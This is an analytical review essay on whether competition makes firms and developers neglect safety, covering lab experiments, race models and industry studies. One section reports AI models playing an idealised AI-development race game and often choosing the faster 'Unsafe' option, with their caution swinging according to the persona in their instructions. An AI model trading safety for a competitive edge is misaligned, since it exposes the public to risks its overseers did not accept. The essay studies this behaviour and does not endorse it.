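People can also misjudge a danger even when they know all the rules that produce it. Elga and Oppenheimer, in *The Policy Consequences of Cascade Blindness*, asked participants to run a power company with plants in ten cities and decide how much generating capacity to provide before knowing the exact demand. Spare capacity cost money, but any plant that faced more demand than it could meet crashed.

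For half the participants, the plants were independent. For the others, part of the demand from a crashed plant moved to the plants that were still working. This transfer could prevent waste by using the working plants' spare capacity, but it could also overload them and start a chain of crashes. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions before playing.

In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, those with independent plants earned an average of about $262,000 in game money, while those with linked plants lost about $70,000. All ten plants failed together 73 times in the linked systems and twice in the independent ones. Three to six plants failed together 34 times in the independent systems but never in the linked ones. Elga and Oppenheimer suggest that these smaller failures serve as warnings. Without them, participants kept reducing their safety margins until all ten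 plants failed.

The participants might have been willing to accept a small chance of a large loss. A second experiment tested this by showing some of its 307 participants a graph of the likely profits and losses at each level of capacity. The best strategy would have earned about $830,000 in either system.

| Information shown | Average earnings, independent plants | Average earnings, linked plants |
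|---|---|---|
| No graph | $629,000 | $206,000 |
| Likely number of plant failures | $766,000 | $563,000 |
| Likely profits and losses | $820,000 | $802,000 |

With the profit graph, participants in both systems came within 4 percent of the best possible earnings. This is strong evidence that participants without the graph had misjudged the risk, because people who had knowingly accepted it would have had little reason to change their strategy. The form of a warning also seems to matter, since a graph of likely plant failures helped much less.

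A third experiment, in which 119 participants played for a few dollars of real money, found the same problem. All the plants failed together in 14 percent of rounds with linked plants and in none with independent ones. But participants learned as they played, and the average number of failures fell from 4.3 linked plants and 1.3 independent ones in the first round to about 0.57 of each by the tenth.

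Participants could learn this way because they got a new set of plants after every collapse. A society that lost all its competing suppliers at once might not get another chance. But these collapses were not very rare, and real power companies have specialists and computer models that can provide something like the profit graph.

These experiments had no rival companies. One person controlled all ten plants and bore all the losses, so neither competition nor an externality can explain the results. Elga and Oppenheimer argue that firms and politicians have incentives to link systems and cut safety margins, because the savings are immediate and the danger is hidden, but they did not test this. Their experiments show that people can fail to see the danger of correlated failure, but not that competition creates that danger.

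Elga and Oppenheimer suggest telling operators which parts would have failed without help from the others. This would restore the small warnings that operators lose when parts are linked. They also suggest a circuit breaker that disconnects the rest of a system once a certain number of parts have failed.

### When any one developer can act

A group can make a dangerous mistake even if its members don't tend to underestimate risk. Suppose five developers are deciding whether to release a technology that would do more harm than good, with a true value to society of −1. Each wants to do what is best for society and independently estimates the technology's value. The estimates are correct on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

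A developer will wrongly think the technology is worth releasing if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too high, which happens 16 percent of the time. All five developers make the right decision only 42 percent of the time (0.841^5). In the other 58 percent of cases, at least one releases the technology. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

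| Developers able to act alone | Chance that at least one releases the technology |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

In Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines the danger, whereas here the most optimistic developer does, even though all five developers have the same values and estimate equally well. Training them to avoid a general bias towards optimism would not help, because they have no such bias.

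If the five developers shared their estimates and followed the average, the chance of release would fall to about 1 percent. With a majority vote, it would be about 3 percent. If they couldn't communicate, each could raise its threshold for releasing the technology from an estimate of zero to about 0.8, which would bring the group's chance of error back down to the 16 percent that a single developer would have.

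Requiring all five to agree would create the opposite problem, because one mistaken opponent could block a beneficial technology. If the technology were worth +1 instead of −1, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one of the five wrongly opposed it.

The curse can arise without competition, since nobody in the example gains by being first, but competition could make it worse. If each developer expected a private reward from releasing the technology, worth 0.5 to it on the same scale, it would go ahead whenever its estimate was above −0.5. The chance that at least one of the five did so would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

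Hurrying could have a similar effect. If the developers gathered only a quarter as much evidence, the standard deviation of their errors would typically double, and the chance of release would again be 84 percent, even without the private reward. In Frey's experiment, rivalry reduced the number of draws by a slightly smaller factor, from about 14 to about 4.

These figures also depend on the developers making different mistakes. If all five relied on the same test and so made the same error, the chance of release would be 16 percent, as it is for one developer. Firms that use similar methods may be more likely to fail together, but here their similarity would make it less likely that any of them makes a mistaken release.

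## Experimental races between people and between AI models

Two experiments published in 2026, one with people and one with AI models, let competitors go faster by being less safe. Rivals in the search experiments competed to choose first but did not have this option. Both 2026 experiments adapt a simulation in which developers copy strategies that have done well.

### Developers who copy success

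In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 developers who race in pairs. In their main example, developing safely costs 1 per round, while developing unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The two developers split earnings of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that is always unsafe runs a fixed risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

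Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Occasionally a developer compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to switch to the other's strategy if that strategy earned more. None of them estimates the risk, so unsafe conduct spreads by selection.

When the prize is only about 100 rounds away, it matters far more than the other earnings. Two unsafe developers then reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of disaster. Per unit of time, the unsafe pair earns less than the safe pair if

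p > 1 − 1/s

Selection needs a higher chance of disaster before it favors safety, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival instead of half. Safety spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe conduct spreads even though all the developers would earn more if everyone were safe. Below 33 percent, unsafe conduct also spreads, but it raises the developers' combined earnings. The table applies Han and colleagues' formulas to other speeds and to races among five developers.

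| Speed gained by being unsafe | Unsafe conduct lowers combined earnings if the disaster risk is above | Safety spreads above (two developers) | Safety spreads above (five developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% | 96% |

If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, unsafe conduct hurts the developers as a group only when it makes them less than about 1 percent faster. It would still spread in that case, because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. With a larger gain in speed, all the developers in the model are better off on average if they ignore the risk, but the model doesn't count harm to the public.

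Adding developers makes safety less likely to spread, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins. This agrees with most of Armstrong and colleagues' results, but not with Polborn's.

Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out the safe rival's earnings too. The thresholds stayed the same, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has few other earnings to lose.

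When the prize is very far away and ordinary earnings matter more, developers can be safer than is best for the group's earnings. If nobody monitors safety, selection favors developers who copy their rival's last move over unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent, but unsafe conduct would earn the group more until that chance reached 50 percent. Han and colleagues therefore argue that safety rules would help in some races and do harm in others.

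### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) turned this kind of race into an online game. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose Safe or Unsafe each round. Safe moved the company 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

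After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A company that finished behind faced no setback, however often it had played Unsafe. These rules give the following average earnings in points.

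| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With the 10 percent cap, both players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe, so they have little reason for restraint. With the higher caps, both do far worse if both always play Unsafe, but a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap, that one move carries a 10 percent risk and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

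Participants played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time with both the 60 percent cap and the 90 percent cap. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more often with the 90 percent cap. Participants' willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand by asking them to choose among six gambles, did not predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent cap after seeing these results. Participants in that group played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for participants' backgrounds and earlier moves in the race. In the 10 percent group, 69 percent of participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

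Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The table shows coefficients from their fullest regression and the type of regression they had planned in advance. A positive coefficient means Unsafe play was more likely.

| Predictor | Fullest regression | Planned type of regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
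| Being one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player's own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8. For someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time, this would raise the chance from 50 to 65 percent. Being one step behind would raise it from 50 to 57 percent.

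The evidence that people reacted to their rivals is stronger than the evidence that falling behind made them reckless. The planned type of regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, which roughly halves the coefficient for the rival's last move. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect these differences between pairs.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It loses statistical significance if the fullest regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also appears only when both players have just played Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, so players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again.

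The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to play Unsafe, since it earned them more in every round and they risked a setback only if they caught up. In a real race, a company that is behind can still cause an accident.

The experiment has further limits as a test of whether competition leads people to neglect rare catastrophes. All the participants were in a race, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more careful without one. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out the harm that a shared catastrophe does to others. The setback was also not rare, since a winner who had played Unsafe at the average rate faced a 6 percent chance of one with the lowest cap and a 51 percent chance with the highest. Finally, the game displayed each player's current risk, so nobody could overlook it as people do when they learn from experience.

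### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of the models and the people in the original experiment played Unsafe.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
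| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played Unsafe in 22 and 33 percent of the first five rounds, respectively, averaged over the three caps. Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time with the 10 percent cap and almost never with the 90 percent cap. It therefore used the better of the earnings table's two constant strategies for the pair at both caps. However, the models raced copies of themselves while the people raced strangers, and restraint may be easier against a copy.

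The people's moves also varied much more than the models' did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns and all of Opus 5's fell into two. Companies that let the same model make such decisions might therefore all be careful or all be careless, although the experiment did not test this.

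GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move. In a statistical model that predicted choices, that move accounted for 7 percent of the weight for GPT-5.4-nano, 48 percent for people and 51 percent for Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race, and those of two Gemini models depended most on the cap.

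In some races, Pham and colleagues' instructions to the model described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, the correlation between measured risk preference and Unsafe play was almost zero. An AI model's caution in this game may therefore depend more on who writes its instructions than on the stakes.

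Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose, but this is weak evidence about the effect of more rivals, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

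In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. The order reversed when the instructions described a risk-seeking executive. Players in last place then chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time, and leaders 63 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders were the players who had already taken more risks, since Unsafe moves are faster. This could also explain why, in the human experiment, the estimated effect of position changed sign after an Unsafe move.

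It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices shifted when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with meaningless letters or presented the same game with a different story. They did not report this test for the seven models above, which may have understood the game much better.

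### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

People have also acted out AI races in much more detail. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers developed from 2018 onwards, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, data and computing power while trying to develop "radically transformative" AI, and they can negotiate, spy on each other or use military force.

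*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that recurred in 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. An expert in eliciting judgments questioned the three lead facilitators, who had run almost 200 hours of play. The facilitators recalled that companies usually raced each other, and that companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams frequently reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Agreements to slow down usually required governments to step in, and deception was common even after the players had signed one.

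The games include dangers that the simpler models leave out. A losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI, so a race could end in war without any technical accident. Theft of AI systems or the methods behind them was among the most common events. Theft would narrow the leader's advantage, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller advantage takes fewer precautions. Theft could also give rivals the same hidden flaws.

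However, the games are a weak test of whether competition causes these outcomes. The designers built them around a race and did not run a version without one for comparison. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence how people play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also rely on the facilitators' memories, and they use words such as "often" instead of reporting how many of the 43 games followed a pattern. The games are more useful for suggesting how a race could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

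### Taking risks with and without a rival

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested 240 students in Maastricht both with and without a rival. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one four times a second, tending to fall. They could stop it at any time within 90 seconds, but if it reached zero it stayed there. In the contest, the student in each pair who stopped at the higher number won €1.50.

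Stopping immediately is a poor strategy against a rival who does the same, because it gives only a 50 percent chance of winning. If the number has a moderate tendency to fall, a student who waits for 16 will reach it before zero about 87 percent of the time. Theory therefore predicts that rivals will wait rather than stop immediately, even though the number falls on average.

When the students played alone, their chance of winning the prize was the number at which they stopped, divided by 30. Because the number tended to fall, the best choice was always to stop immediately.

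| Average change per second | Let it run, with a rival | Let it run, alone | Average final number, with a rival | Average final number, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| −0.24 | 82.0% | 79.2% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| −1.3 | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The students took about as much risk alone as they did against a rival. When the fall was steepest, they finished slightly lower alone than against a rival, so rivalry may have made them a little more careful. If Embrey and colleagues had run only the contest, its results would have looked like good evidence that competition causes risk-taking. They suggest that some students took risks because they enjoyed gambling.

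Rivalry may still have mattered in some conditions. When the fall was moderate, students who played the contest first were 12.5 percentage points more likely to let the number run when facing a rival than when playing alone. Students who played alone first showed no such increase. The experiment is strong evidence that risky behavior in a contest can have causes other than the contest, but weaker evidence that rivalry has no effect.

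Other experiments vary how intense the competition is. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests with two and eight players and varied how much small differences in performance affected the outcome. People were most inclined to take extra risks when there were more players and small differences mattered more. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) studied 657 finance professionals. Those underperforming took more risks when they faced rankings or tournament prizes, while a comparison group of students responded only to the prizes.

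Taking a risk can be a sensible way to win these contests, but it never was in the tournament that Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed for *No guts, no glory*. Each of 192 Norwegian students started every round with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a lottery with a 20 percent chance of winning. The player with the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize. In a group of four, someone who bets less than the other three wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51 percent of the time. The best bet is therefore zero, whatever the others do and however much a player likes risk.

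| Tournament | Average bet | Bets of zero | Bets of all 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Four players, who learned the winner's score each round | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |

In Eriksen and Kvaløy's experiment, people bet more when they had more rivals, although the best bet was zero in every version. This suggests that stronger competition can worsen people's judgment as well as change their incentives. Every version included rivals, so the experiment does not show how betting with competition compares to betting without it.

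Learning the winner's score made players bet more, although it could have helped them discover the best strategy. The higher the winner's score in one round, the more the other players bet in the next. High scores came from people who had bet a lot and been lucky, but the losers did not learn the scores of others who had bet a lot and lost.

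## Industries in which competition changed

The students in these contests had little money at stake. Firms risk far more, but comparing competitive industries with concentrated ones can mislead, because rivals tend to appear where business is already good. A booming town, for example, attracts new banks and also borrows more, so a link between the number of banks and the amount of lending doesn't show that competition increased lending, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To separate cause from effect, researchers need something outside the firms' control that changed how much they competed.

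Under a nineteenth-century US banking law, the owners of a new national bank (one with a federal charter) had to put in twice as much of their own money in a town of more than 6,000 inhabitants as in a smaller town. New rivals could therefore enter more easily in a town just below that threshold than in one just above it, although two such towns would otherwise be much alike.

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) found in *The effects of banking competition on growth and financial stability* that banks lent more in towns with lower barriers to entry. The extra lending was associated with more local economic activity, but these banks also took more risk and were more likely to default.

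The main problem with this inference is that the law affected more than entry. A new bank with half the capital can absorb only half the losses, so it might fail more often even without rivals. The comparison is cleanest among banks that were already open. The rule that Carlson and colleagues use applied to opening a bank, so for existing banks it changed only the threat of new competition.

The owners of these banks had unusually strong reasons to be careful. The United States had no federal deposit insurance, and shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. Competition still increased risk-taking. That doesn't prove the bankers underweighted the danger, since they may have accepted a higher risk of failure in return for more profit. The result also concerns individual bank failures, and is weak evidence about whether many banks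 would fail at once.

### Businesses that lose money when they stop

Nuclear power is a second case, with a different result. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility charges prices that cover its costs, while the new owners had to accept the wholesale market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

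In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. This removes nationwide trends, and she also adjusted for differences in the plants' technology and size. Four measures of danger fell at the sold reactors relative to the others: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

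The reactors also ran more after the sales, so there were more hours in which something could go wrong. In a summary of her research, Hausman cites Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's finding that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Her explanation is that a plant in a competitive market earns money only while it operates. A reactor costs much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with, so its owner loses a large profit each day it is offline. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a shutdown costs its owner $480,000 a day, before any repairs. A regulated utility that recovers its costs from customers has less reason to avoid shutdowns.

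The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined deregulation's effect on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*.

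A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that competition made reactors safer. The evidence is stronger that competition did not make ordinary incidents much more common. Even that may not be due to competition alone, because the reactors changed owners when they entered the market, and some of the new owners may have been better at running them.

Unsafe airlines also lose business, since a crash destroys an aircraft and may frighten passengers away. The US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which let airlines compete much more freely, although federal safety rules stayed in place. An article published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favors deregulation, describes a test by the economist Nancy Rose, who calculated the trend in accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1986. Actual rates after deregulation were close to the trend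 or slightly below it.

This is weaker evidence than the nuclear comparison, because deregulation applied to every US airline at once, leaving no similar group under the old rules. If better aircraft or air traffic control would otherwise have cut accidents faster than the old trend, deregulation could have made flying more dangerous without the test showing it.

Airlines under financial pressure seem to be less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller ones. The main weakness of this evidence is that something else, such as poor management, could cause both low profits and accidents.

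The two findings are compatible. If low profits make an airline less safe, competition would increase accidents only to the extent that it reduced profits, much as in Evans and Gilpatric's model of firms that could go bankrupt. Rose's data cover airlines, not aircraft makers, so they have little bearing on the design of an airliner such as the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Customers and prizes that reward carelessness

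In vehicle inspection, many customers prefer a careless supplier. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages compete for customers in other ways, including by passing cars that should fail. A satisfied driver may return for repairs worth thousands of dollars a year. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, according to *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013).

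Researchers analyzed 28 million car tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After adjusting for the neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage, they found that the pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Since 7 percent of cars fail, that is equivalent to about one in 80 failures becoming a pass.

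No outside change like the banking law altered how much competition the garages faced. Garages choose their locations, and busy streets may attract cars in better condition. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city government's or an electric utility's. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby.

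Pass rates at garages without outside customers fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby garage. That is a little odd, because rivals should make no difference to them. Organizations in crowded areas may have older or more heavily used vehicles, or differ in some other way that the study couldn't measure.

Other results support the idea that competition caused the leniency. One way to cheat is to erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, and the rules made this easier for cars built before 2001. Rivals had a larger effect on the pass rates of cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Rivals had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition.

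Even so, nearby rivals seem to account for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed. The 0.2-mile limit may understate the role of competition, because drivers can also use a garage half a mile away.

Unlike drivers, who want lenient tests, scientists generally want accurate results. But competition can reduce quality in science too, because much of the reward goes to whoever publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this among researchers who work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins. These researchers deposit their structures in a public database, which scores each one on measures such as how well it fits the experimental data. The database also records when the researchers collected their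 data and submitted the result.

Hill and Stein examined 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. They used facts available before work on a structure began, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted promise with those at the 10th. About 10 percent of the promising proteins were involved in a race between two teams, compared with 6 percent of the others. Researchers finished projects on the promising proteins two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, so careless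 scientists choosing popular topics cannot explain most of it.

The main problem with this estimate is that important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for molecule size reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups had less reason to race, and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures.

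| Promising proteins compared with less promising ones | Ordinary laboratories | Publicly funded mapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

If the mapping groups behave as researchers would without a race, competition accounts for about 0.4 standard deviations of the fall in quality. It could account for more if these groups also cared somewhat about being first.

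In a more direct comparison, structures in a recorded race took about five months less to complete than other structures, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races are a poor measure of competition, because researchers hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. This is plausible, but it means the estimated effect on quality depends on indirect measures of competition.

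Hill and Stein then surveyed 309 structural biologists, asking some to imagine a project that another team was almost certainly working on and others to imagine one that probably nobody else was working on. Those with an imagined rival expected to submit a paper after 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly less quality control, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions. For the more demanding precautions, such as repeating the main experiment, the reduction was 5 to 10 percent.

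A larger survey, with 8,237 responses across several sciences, gave similar results. Respondents might not admit to cutting corners, so the surveys may understate the effect on quality. But of these studies, the surveys provide the clearest evidence that the prospect of a rival leads people to hurry.

### When competition increases care

Competition seems to make firms more careful when carelessness quickly costs them money, and less careful when carelessness helps them win customers or prizes. The table compares the five settings.

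| Setting | Who can judge safety or quality? | Who bears the harm? | Who checks? | Does care pay in an ordinary year? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Specialists | The owner, and the public in a large accident | A regulator that can close plants | Yes, by preventing shutdowns | Little change or fewer incidents |
| Airlines | Specialists, though everyone sees crashes | The airline and its passengers | A regulator | Often, by preventing accidents and lost bookings | Accidents stayed near their earlier trend |
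| National banks | Depositors, with difficulty | Owners and depositors | Federal examiners | Not always, as riskier loans can earn more | More risk and more defaults |
| Emissions tests | Drivers, who want a pass | People who breathe the air | State auditors | No, strict garages lose customers | More cars pass |
| Protein structures | Other scientists | Scientists who use the structure | Reviewers and public quality scores | Only if it doesn't cost the team first place | Faster and probably worse work |

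Showing customers how safe a product is helps only if they want safety and can still choose another supplier. New York drivers could tell which garages were lenient, and went to them. In protein research, anyone can look up the quality scores, but by the time they do, a hurried team may already have received the credit for being first. Similarly, publishing the results of an AI company's safety tests may have little effect if its customers care more about what the product can do.

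It also helps if firms bear the loss themselves, but that may not be enough. The owners of national banks could lose more than they had invested, yet easier entry still led to more defaults. At the garages, by contrast, almost all of the harm from a false pass falls on other people, so the externality is even larger than in the five-firm example.

Inspection works best when owners lose more by breaking a rule than by keeping it. Hausman emphasizes that her explanation depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants. Under such a regulator, a reactor's owner can lose weeks of profit over a fault that has harmed no one. New York audited its garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, but revoked only 66 licenses and suspended 109. A garage that passed a few cars it should have failed therefore had a good chance of keeping its license and its customers.

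The financial reward for operating safely also depends on the firm having a profitable future. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs because the owner would have few future profits to protect. Rose's finding about less profitable airlines suggests a similar problem. A successful technology company may therefore respond to competition differently from one that expects to run out of money within a year.

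These explanations are reasonable, but they come from only five settings, which differ in many other ways. No study varied inspection or liability while keeping everything else the same, so the results can't show how much each condition matters or whether a strict regulator could make up for customers who prefer carelessness.

### From frequent failures to unprecedented disasters

None of these studies measures how competition affects the risk of catastrophe. Hausman acknowledges this about her own study, in which she assumes that fires, malfunctions and similar events become more common when the risk of disaster rises. Her assumption has some support. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, introducing a paper by the nuclear specialists Blandford and May, notes that small incidents may foreshadow larger accidents and help engineers avoid them.

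*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that nuclear accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. If accidents became half as common and three times as costly, the expected loss would rise by 50 percent, even though a count of accidents would show an improvement.

The same paper put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at $166 billion, more than any plant owner could expect to pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act required nuclear plants to have about $660 million in liability cover when Dubin and Rothwell (1987) studied it in *Preparing for the Improbable*. Congress has since raised the requirement, but the 1987 amount is less than half of 1 percent of the cost of Fukushima.

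Competition may therefore encourage some precautions and discourage others. Suppose a nuclear plant can buy a better pump or a higher sea wall, each costing $1 million a year. The pump prevents an average of five days of shutdown a year. A plant in a competitive market loses $480,000 for each day it is shut down, so the pump is worth $2.4 million a year to its owner. The sea wall reduces the yearly chance of a $166 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That reduction is worth $8.3 million a year to society, but only $250,000 to an owner that could lose at most $5 billion.

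A competitive plant would buy the pump but not the wall. A regulated utility that could charge its customers for both might build the wall but be less careful about the pump. Moving the plant into a competitive market could then reduce the number of shutdowns while making a catastrophe more likely. There is no evidence that this happened at US reactors, though Hausman's measures might not have detected it. A safety regulator could also require the wall whether or not the plant faced competition.

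Actual disasters are also too rare to settle the question. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* estimated that, with 388 reactors operating, there was a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Even if competition had doubled the risk at each of fifty reactors, the chance that none of them would have such an accident in ten years would be at least 97 percent.

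The protein study may be more informative about unprecedented disasters in one respect, because it measured how people worked as well as how the work turned out. A team that hurries and repeats fewer experiments may miss a serious flaw as well as a minor one. Scientists can often repair poor work later. New versions of the same proteins eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attributed to racing. They estimate that the repairs cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion over several decades. But there may be no chance to make repairs if a technology's first serious failure is a catastrophe.

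Regulators can also act before the first disaster by penalizing companies that omit a precaution. For example, they can close a reactor with inadequate safeguards. Under Tan's proposal, AI developers would lose a deposit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The New York garages suggest a weakness in that proposal. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, a certifier would have a reason to be lenient, and a dangerous system might cause no visible harm for years after it was certified.

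## Whether competitors fail at the same time

The industry studies mostly measured each firm's performance separately. But a step that makes each firm safer can also make it more likely that they all fail together.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) describe this problem among banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over several kinds of assets is less likely to fail, because it can usually absorb a loss on one of them. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, a loss that ruins one of them will ruin the others too.

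In a simple example, two banks can invest in two assets, farm loans and shipping loans. Returns on the two assets are independent and normally distributed around zero, and a bank that holds only one of them loses enough to fail in 5 percent of years.

| How the banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
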